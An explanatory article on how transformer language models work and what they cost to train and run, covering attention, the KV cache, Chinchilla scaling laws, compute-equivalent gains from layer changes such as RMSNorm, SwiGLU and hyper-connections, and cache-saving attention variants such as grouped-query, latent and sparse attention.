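# Architecture and training-loss advances in transformer language models, and why many go unpublished

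## How a transformer language model works and what it costs to run

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, keep revising that design and describing their revisions. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed 14 model families through 59 release records and found that their designs grew more varied. Developers of the strongest closed models, which outsiders can use only as a service, say little about their designs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) notes that even exact parameter counts remain undisclosed.

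What a revision is worth depends on which cost it lowers, and the costs follow from how the model works.

### One token's path through the model

The first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), was a translation system. Its encoder processed the source sentence, and its decoder produced the translation. GPT, Claude and Llama use only a decoder, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Earlier recurrent networks carried a running summary from one word to the next, so a sentence of n words took n steps in sequence. A transformer handles all positions of a training text at once, which made much larger training runs practical but requires comparing every pair of positions, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

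A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table then supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-3, that vector has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 layers, according to the online chapter *Transformers*. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the model also needs information about each token's position, which the 2017 design added to the embedding.

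Each layer has two parts, and attention comes first. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the second token matters to the first. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

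where d is the length of each query and key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for a token is the average of the values under those weights. In "the dog slept because it was tired", the query for "it" might match the key for "dog" closely, and the value for "dog" would then make up most of the output at "it".

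Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries, d, in each vector. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores make the gradients of softmax, which training uses to adjust parameters, nearly vanish. A decoder also needs a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. Softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so the prediction at each position depends only on the text up to that point.

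One attention operation produces only one average per token, so a layer runs several operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the layer combines their results. The 2017 model had eight heads of 64 dimensions each, which together make a vector of 512.

The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and projects the result back down. It contains most of the model's parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard layout, in which a layer of width w has about 4w² parameters in attention and 8w² in the feed-forward part. Across GPT-3's 96 layers, the two parts total 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion.

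Each of the two parts adds its output to its input vector through a residual connection, and a normalization step rescales the vector to keep training stable. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the next token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

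### The loss, pretraining and post-training

During pretraining, the model runs over a very large body of text, and its parameters are adjusted to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the correct tokens in a three-token text get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is 4 in this example. On average, the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Curiosity's reference page *Perplexity* notes that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better reasoning or instruction-following.

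A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training makes it a usable assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on human preferences or tasks with checkable answers. Gains from this stage need to be measured separately. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers only improvements in pretraining and leaves out fine-tuning and prompting methods, which can significantly raise a finished model's scores in programming or mathematics.

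### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Running a trained model, or inference, has two phases, which Pope, Douglas and colleagues call prefill and decode in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022). During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

When generating text, the system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to run the entire text through the model again for every new token. It can reuse them because the mask prevents later tokens from changing them. Without the cache, generating n tokens takes work proportional to n² in the feed-forward layers and n³ in attention. The cache reduces this to n and n², according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

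The remaining n² is the quadratic growth of attention's computation, and prefill does all of that computation at once. Attention pairs each token with itself and every earlier token, so a 1,000-token prompt involves about 500,000 pairs and a 10,000-token prompt about 50 million. This hardly matters for short prompts, because the rest of the model requires much more arithmetic. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention scores add only 1.4% to the arithmetic for a model of GPT-3's width at its full context of 2,048 tokens. They would require as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at about 147,000 tokens, a length current models reach.

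When decoding for a single request, the chip is limited by how fast it can read memory. For each new token it must read every weight, and it does only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, that is one operation per byte. Google's TPU v5e chip can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Batching requests from many users helps because each read of the weights then serves the whole batch, and at around 240 simultaneous requests the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Batching doesn't help attention in the same way, because each request has its own KV cache and the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch size. In prefill, the many tokens of a prompt share each read of the weights, so arithmetic is the limit. The two phases differ enough that data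 centers commonly run them on separate machines, according to *HyPAIC* (2026).

A lower bound on the time for one decoding step follows directly:

step time ≥ (size of weights + number of requests × cache per request) / memory bandwidth

The cache for each request takes up 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number, where the 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. For LLaMA 2-13B, an older open-weight model from Meta with 40 layers and 40 heads of dimension 128, this comes to 0.8 megabytes per token, or 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. The caches for four such texts take up more memory than the model's 26 gigabytes of weights.

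*How To Scale Your Model* works through the example for eight TPU v5e chips with 128 gigabytes of memory in total. One request can get at most about 200 tokens a second, and eight together can get about 660. Sixteen would not fit, because they would need 133 gigabytes. If the cache were a fifth of the size and nothing else changed, 64 requests would fit and the maximum would rise to about 3,750 tokens a second. These are best cases, and *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the same bound as a minimum time to compare with measured times. Even so, the figures show why so much design work has gone into the cache. Llama-3.1-405B has about thirty times the parameters of LLaMA 2-13B but stores only about 500 kilobytes per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). Its cache is this small because groups of heads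 share keys and values in the later Llama models.

### Training compute and the scaling law

Training costs follow a simpler rule. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many again. Total training compute is therefore about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

for N parameters and D training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule for models whose context is short relative to their width, where the attention scores add little. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations by this count.

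Chinchilla was a test of a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final loss L with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, trained at that ratio, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, a quarter as much training data and about the same training compute.

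The original paper's recipe was correct, but the constants it published for its fitted curve were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the paper and refitted the curve. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, so the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the paper's other two methods. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) made a further check from the published figures, which also supports equal scaling.

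With the corrected constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366), the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Only the last two terms, about 0.16 in total, could be removed. Raising parameters and tokens by a fifth each multiplies the compute by 1.44 and lowers the predicted loss by only 0.01. The small differences in loss common in papers on architecture can therefore be worth a lot of money.

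This is why researchers convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a change reduces the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the old design needs 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 5 × 10²³, the gain is 2. In the Chinchilla example, a new layer that lowered the loss by 0.01 at no extra compute would have a gain of about 1.44, because the old design would need 1.44 times as much compute to match it. The estimate depends on the fitted curve, and some of the curve's constants are very uncertain (the standard error on B is more than half its value). The gain also applies to a particular scale. A change that improved one of the exponents would give a larger gain in larger runs, but most published techniques don't change the exponents, according to the summary of earlier studies in *Fast and Simplex* (2025). Better planning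 also counts as a gain. Ho and colleagues calculated that following Hoffmann's scaling law instead of Kaplan's cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

### Three different savings

A compute-equivalent gain accounts only for training compute. It leaves out the chip time needed at inference for each token of a prompt or an answer. It also leaves out memory, which determines how many chips a model needs and how many requests they can hold. A change that reduces one of these three can leave the others unchanged or increase them.

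Storing weights at lower precision saves memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 at 4 bits, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). Lower precision usually saves time too, because decoding consists mostly of reading weights. Reducing precision after training saves no training compute. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces arithmetic but not storage. In Patel and Singh's table, Mixtral 8×7B has 12.9 billion active parameters per token, but it must keep all 46.7 billion in memory.

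Developers also deliberately spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A larger model could have reached the same loss with less training compute, but each answer would have cost more. Some changes to attention similarly give up some quality to lower running costs. Developers have adopted a design in which all the heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads but makes the model slightly worse for the same training compute.

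## Changes to layers, normalization and depth, and how much each saves

A layer in a current open-weight model still has the two parts of the 2017 design, attention and a feed-forward network. Developers have changed where and how the layer normalizes its vectors, what the feed-forward network computes, and how attention accounts for position. Each change takes a few lines of code, and most save less than half of the training compute.

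### The standard layer

The 2017 transformer normalized after each sublayer (attention or feed-forward), so a sublayer F turned its input x into Norm(x + F(x)). Later models compute

x + F(Norm(x))

In the original order, every sublayer rescales the whole running sum, including what earlier layers contributed. The newer order, called pre-norm, normalizes only the sublayer's input, so the sum itself passes from the first layer to the last without rescaling. This makes deep models easier to train. By 2021 every current implementation had switched to pre-norm, according to Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), whose paper *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* compared dozens of proposed changes in a single codebase.

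The normalization itself became simpler. Layer normalization, the original method, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

Here γ is a learned scale for each entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5, so it becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) before scaling. The aim was to save time, and in tests by Narang and colleagues, training ran 5% faster. The loss also fell slightly, from 1.838 to 1.821.

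In the feed-forward part, the original formula W₂ max(0, W₁x) gave way to SwiGLU:

W₂ (Swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish is a smooth version of max(0, z), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so one projection of x acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through. The third matrix adds parameters, so developers usually make the middle of the network about a third narrower. With parameters and arithmetic held equal, Narang and colleagues measured a loss of 1.789 with the gate and 1.838 without it. Most of that gain seems to come from the multiplication, because a version that multiplied the two projections without Swish reached 1.798.

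Rotary encoding represents position inside every attention layer instead of in the embedding. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in the plane and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · (R(n − m)k)

The rotations therefore affect the score only through the distance between the two tokens. If a pair turns by 0.1 radians per position, its rotations at tokens 10 and 15 differ by 0.5 radians, and so do its rotations at tokens 1,010 and 1,015. Different pairs turn at different speeds, which lets the model distinguish both near and distant positions.

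QK-norm, a more recent addition, keeps attention scores from growing too large. Dividing by √d keeps scores moderate only while the entries of queries and keys have a variance near 1, which training doesn't guarantee. QK-norm applies RMSNorm to each query and key before the dot product. Both vectors then have length √d (before any learned scale), so the final score can't exceed √d, or 11.3 for a head of dimension 128. Without such a limit, softmax can put nearly all its weight on one token, and training can become unstable. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that QK-norm raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by about half a percentage point in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and by 1.4 points in a single comparison at 3 billion.

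### What each change saves alone and together

Losses from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the text and the tokenizer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured compute-equivalent gains instead. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer on web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and swapped one component at a time. For each version, they tried several learning rates and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

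| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before the sublayer instead of after (both with RMSNorm) | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of the 2017 position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, an ungated smooth activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization (both before the sublayer) | 1.09× |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

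Other estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1× to 1.7×, and Gundlach and colleagues expect its benefit to depend on the length of the text.

The gains from separate changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reverted the activation, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one. The measured saving was 1.33 times using fitted curves, or 2.7 times using individual training runs. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the original Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one component from a modern model can likewise exaggerate what that component contributed.

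They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. At the same loss of 5.3, all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9× gain, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7×. Multiplying the 7.9× by outside estimates of about 2× for mixture-of-experts layers, 1.6× for tokenizers and 3× for better data gives a total of about 76×.

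### Gains that grow with scale

To find out which gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted each family's best loss L at training compute C with

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one. With exponents this close, the saving from the later changes is nearly the same at any budget.

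For the LSTM, α was only 0.067. Setting the two losses equal gives a transformer gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. The fitted curves imply a gain of 352× for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers when extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the paper takes as the compute level for 2023.

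The other growing gain comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between parameters and tokens. Under Kaplan and colleagues' older rule, parameters grew with compute as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, so the larger the budget, the more oversized the model was for its training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 3.7× at the 2023 level, but they used Hoffmann's original constants. The corrected constants give about 2.3×.

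They estimate a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, less than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field. The two changes whose gains grow with scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The total is very uncertain. The largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so they had to extrapolate over a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve anchored to measured losses. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent far less effort on scaling them. The evidence that the gain grows within the tested range is much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

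Scale dependence also means that the rate of progress depends on the baseline architecture. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs of equal training compute grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

### Published changes that did not carry over

Most proposed changes never entered the standard layer, and a comparison by Narang and colleagues suggests this is because most bring no meaningful improvement. The team rebuilt the changes in one Google codebase around a 223-million-parameter model with an encoder and a decoder. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens with the same settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search for better architectures had found, had a loss of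 1.863, worse than the baseline's 1.838. The changes that helped were mostly small, like SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or made the model larger or slower. Other helpful changes had originated in the same codebase.

The methods might have done better with settings tuned for each one. To check, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. The best lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 at that point. To check for faulty reimplementation, the team also wrote to the researchers behind 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was right. Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements often depend on details of one implementation or task. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which did well in their tests, later became standard in model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, so the comparison had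 some predictive value.

Five years later, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the comparison with newer proposals. They tested 19 modified versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model against a baseline, training each on 23 billion tokens. Repeated baseline runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.2 percentage points in average accuracy. Testing 19 changes at the usual 5% significance level gives a 62% chance of at least one false positive, so the team used a stricter threshold, which only two changes passed.

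The team retrained eight promising changes at 3 billion parameters. One was Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero. Another, HybridNorm, returned to normalizing after the sublayer in the feed-forward part. HybridNorm failed to train in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The other seven changes all kept a positive effect, but their ranking changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth.

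A compute-equivalent gain based on loss alone can also miss large drops in accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax in attention with a sigmoid, which weights each token independently, validation loss was only 2.4% worse, but average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

Some published advances therefore bring no improvement outside the setting that produced them. Small experiments can also underrate a change. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a small experiment would have shown the transformer to be several times better than an LSTM, with no sign that the gain would grow to hundreds of times at larger scales. A change that starts out worse but improves faster with scale would look like a failure in the same test. Telling these cases apart takes runs at several scales, and most researchers can't afford the larger ones.

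### New connections between layers

Recent work examines the residual connection. Under pre-norm, its running sum grows with depth, so each layer's output makes up a shrinking share of the total (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

Hyper-connections replace the single running sum with several parallel ones, usually four. With these streams stacked as the rows of a matrix X, a sublayer F computes

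X_new = BX + c F(aX)

The weights in a combine the streams into one input of the normal width. The weights in c distribute the output back over the streams, and the 4 × 4 matrix B mixes the streams with one another. Because F is no wider than before, the arithmetic barely increases. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports an increase from 13.36 to 13.38 billion operations per token and a drop in loss from 2.581 to 2.559. In a mixture-of-experts model, hyper-connections matched the baseline on many metrics with half the training tokens.

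B can make training unstable because a signal from an early layer passes through the B of every later sublayer. A factor of 1.1 at each of 100 sublayers would amplify the signal almost 14,000 times. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured amplification of up to about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss jumped around step 12,000. They then required B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Such matrices and their products can only average the streams. The model computes B by exponentiating each entry of a raw matrix, then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result meets the constraints only approximately, but peak amplification dropped to 1.6.

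The constrained version, mHC, ended training with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and its score on grade-school math problems rose from 46.7% to 53.8%. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a drop of 0.02 corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. This is only a rough guide, because the model and training text were different, but it is consistent with the halved token count in the 2024 paper. Xie and colleagues report that the advantage shrank slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek, where they work, later used mHC in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

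Later experiments suggest that the constrained mixing contributes almost nothing. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 15-billion-parameter models with different parts removed. The ordinary model had a loss of 1.678, mHC had 1.659, and a version that kept the learned weights a and c but did no mixing had 1.660. With a and c fixed, unconstrained mixing also reached 1.660, but constrained mixing gave no gain. In an earlier ablation by Xie and colleagues, mixing brought most of the benefit, which is consistent with these results because they tested it without the constraint. Learned weights and unconstrained mixing seem to provide much the same improvement, and the constraint that makes mixing safe also removes most of its benefit.

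Removing the mixing can reduce training time further. mHC adds less than 1% to the arithmetic but 7% to 27% to training time, because every sublayer has to read and write four streams. Zhang and colleagues removed the mixing and computed the weights for four sublayers at once, which cut the extra time to 2.4% at the largest width they tested. At 30 billion parameters, this simpler version and mHC both had a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for the ordinary model. Hy4 preview, a 2026 model from Tencent, also leaves out the mixing.

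Attention Residuals, from the Chinese developer Kimi, replace the plain sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted average. In the formula given in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer has a learned query and uses softmax to set the weights. To save memory, another version sums the outputs within each block of layers and attends to those sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses it.

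In the 1.2-billion-parameter tests by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, Attention Residuals lowered average accuracy by 6 percentage points and hyper-connections lowered it by 2. They tested a simplified version of hyper-connections, without the full mixing on the input side, so their result is weak evidence about the original. The difference in scale or implementation could explain the conflicting results for Attention Residuals.

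### Looped models

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so a model can be deep without storing many layers. Early attempts did badly. When Narang and colleagues used the same parameters for every layer, the loss rose from 1.838 to 2.164.

Newer designs loop only the middle layers. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) built a model with 4 opening layers, 10 middle layers that run three times and 4 closing layers, so it applies 38 layers but stores only 18. After each pass through the middle layers, hyper-connections with a simplified B carry the result into the next pass, which lets the passes differ slightly although they use the same weights. With 991 million parameters, the model reached a perplexity of 8.49, against 8.60 for an ordinary 38-layer model with 2.02 billion. Looping without hyper-connections gave 8.68.

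This saves memory for weights, which matters most on phones and other small devices. Each token still passes through 38 layers, and training speed was almost the same, at 180,000 tokens a second against 181,000. The KV cache doesn't shrink either, since every pass produces its own keys and values. The quality advantage may fade with longer training. The smallest Hyperloop model was ahead of its ordinary counterpart after 12.5 billion tokens, at 14.40 to 14.65 (lower is better), but slightly behind after 100 billion, at 12.19 to 12.15.

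Looping can also add depth to a model of fixed size, but *UpLoop* (2026) points out that each training token then takes more compute. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues that the fair comparison is with an ordinary model that spends the same compute on more width, depth or data. *Parcae* (2026) covers part of that comparison. With the parameter count fixed, the best number of passes grew as about C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as C^0.78, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute called for about 2.5 times as many passes and 6 times as many tokens. Fixing the parameter count excludes the option of training a larger model, which is often better for developers with enough memory.

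## Attention variants that store or read less of the context

The layer changes described so far do not shrink the KV cache. To reduce the memory or time that long contexts require, developers either store fewer numbers for each token or have each new token read fewer of the earlier ones. Storing fewer numbers saves memory and usually time, because decoding consists mostly of reading. The second approach saves time but often no memory, since a later query may need a token that the current one skips.

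With the original multi-head attention, a model with 64 layers and 64 attention heads of dimension 128 in each layer stores 64 keys and 64 values per layer for every token, or 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, this comes to 2 MiB per token across all layers, and 256 GiB for a text of 131,072 tokens (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte). The system has to read all these keys and values to generate each new token.

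### Fewer numbers per token

In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. Each head keeps its own query, so the heads can still attend to different tokens, but they all match against the same 128-number key and average the same values. In the example, the cache shrinks by a factor of 64, to 4 GiB. The model loses some quality because different heads can no longer use different keys and values for the same token.

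Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. With eight groups, a layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, and the cache takes 32 GiB. More groups bring the model closer to multi-head attention but use more memory. Tan and colleagues note in their survey that developers can convert a trained multi-head model to this design instead of training a new one. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have used grouped-query attention.

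Sharing keys and values barely reduces the arithmetic. All 64 queries still need a dot product with a key for every earlier token, so processing a long prompt takes about as much computation as before. The benefit comes in decoding, where reading the cache is the bottleneck.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its V2 model, stores one compressed vector per token and derives the keys and values of all heads from it. A learned matrix W compresses the token's vector h into a latent c, and each head i has two matrices that expand it again:

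c = W h, kᵢ = Uᵢ c, vᵢ = Vᵢ c

Only c goes into the cache. When decoding, the model doesn't need to rebuild the keys at all, because

qᵢ · (Uᵢ c) = (Uᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c

It can multiply the query by Uᵢᵀ once and compare the result directly with every stored latent. Similarly, it averages the latents first and then applies Vᵢ once.

Rotary position encoding interferes with this shortcut. It would put a rotation between qᵢ and Uᵢ that depends on the distance to each token, so the model could no longer prepare one query for all tokens. DeepSeek therefore stores a small additional key, shared by all heads, and applies the rotation only to this key. Each layer then stores 576 numbers per token, 512 for the latent and 64 for the additional key, and the cache in the example takes 9 GiB.

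That is more than multi-query attention needs, but every head again has its own keys and values. Apart from the treatment of position, grouped-query attention is a special case of latent attention in which c lists the eight keys and eight values, and the expansion copies them to the heads of each group. A latent of 2,048 numbers could therefore do everything grouped-query attention can. DeepSeek's is much smaller, so quality depends on how well 576 numbers capture what the heads need.

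Latent attention keeps a small cache but requires more arithmetic. In the shortcut form, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 128 and averages vectors of 512 instead of 128, which is about four times the work per token read. This is a good trade during decoding, which usually leaves arithmetic units idle. In prefill, where arithmetic is the limit, the model can avoid this extra work by expanding the latents into ordinary keys and values.

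### Sharing the cache across layers

Cross-layer attention lets some layers reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer while computing their own queries and attention weights. If each pair of layers shares one set of keys and values, the grouped-query cache in the example falls from 32 to 16 GiB. The amount of data read stays the same, because the two layers run one after the other and each reads the keys and values for all 131,072 tokens.

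A related design also saves computation. In the model that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, the upper 20 of 40 layers get their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. Only the last 128 prompt tokens therefore have to pass through the upper layers, which need them as local context. This nearly halves the computation in prefill, and the model uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token but 16 billion for each generated one. DeepSeek designed it for agents, which read long files and tool outputs.

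### Sliding windows

The simplest way to read less is to limit a layer to the most recent tokens. A layer with a window of 1,024 compares each token with at most 1,024 others and can delete everything older, which saves computation and memory. If three in four layers of the grouped-query example have such a window, the 16 layers without one store 8 GiB and the other 48 store about 0.2 GiB, so the cache shrinks from 32 to 8.2 GiB. Prefill also computes about a quarter as many query–key pairs.

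Models need the remaining full layers for distant facts. Little information seems to travel that far through the windows, although each layer can pass it on by up to another 1,023 tokens. Every layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a 128-token window, and all but the first two also have long-range attention. Rebuilding a lost window cache exactly would require reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer. DeepSeek found that reprocessing only the last 128 tokens in total had a negligible effect on the answers, as long as the long-range cache was intact.

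Adding windows to a model after training can also disrupt its output. Models trained with full attention often put a lot of weight on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, and a window drops these once the text outgrows it. StreamingLLM keeps them along with the most recent tokens. The model can then continue over very long texts, but it can't retrieve anything from the tokens in between.

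### Selecting tokens with a learned scorer

A window keeps tokens by position, whatever they contain. Learned selection, usually called sparse attention, chooses them by content. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the version that DeepSeek first released in September 2025. For a new token t, a small scorer gives every earlier token s the score

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(0, qⱼ · k)

Here qⱼ is the query of scoring head j and wⱼ is that head's weight, both computed from token t, and k is a short key computed from token s. If two scoring heads have dot products of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the score is 1.5. The layer then takes the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention only on those. At the end of a 131,072-token text, the layer attends to one token in 64.

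A token is either in the top 2,048 or out, so the usual training loss provides no gradient for improving the scorer. DeepSeek trained the scorer to imitate full attention instead. It started from an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and summed the attention weights of all heads to get a target distribution over the earlier tokens. It first trained only the scorer, on 2.1 billion tokens, using the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) as the loss. It then turned on selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, so that the other parameters could adapt to reading only the chosen tokens.

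In tests by outside groups, the sparse model scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, which uses stories. The sparse model's additional training somewhat favors it in this comparison, but sparse attention seems unlikely to have caused a large loss on such tasks. Ding notes in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) that the change reportedly cut the cost of long-context training and serving by more than half.

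### What the scorer costs

Selection doesn't shrink the cache, and the scorer's keys add to it. If these keys take 128 one-byte numbers per token in each layer, the cache in the latent attention example grows from 9 to 10 GiB. But to generate a token, the system reads only 1.1 GiB, made up of 1 GiB of scorer keys and 0.14 GiB for the 2,048 chosen tokens.

| Design in the example | Stored (GiB) | Read per generated token (GiB) |
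|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 256 | 256 |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 32 | 32 |
| Grouped-query, pairs of layers sharing | 16 | 32 |
| Grouped-query, three layers in four with a 1,024-token window | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Latent, 576 numbers | 9 | 9 |
| Latent, with 2,048 selected tokens | 10 | 1.1 |
| Multi-query | 4 | 4 |

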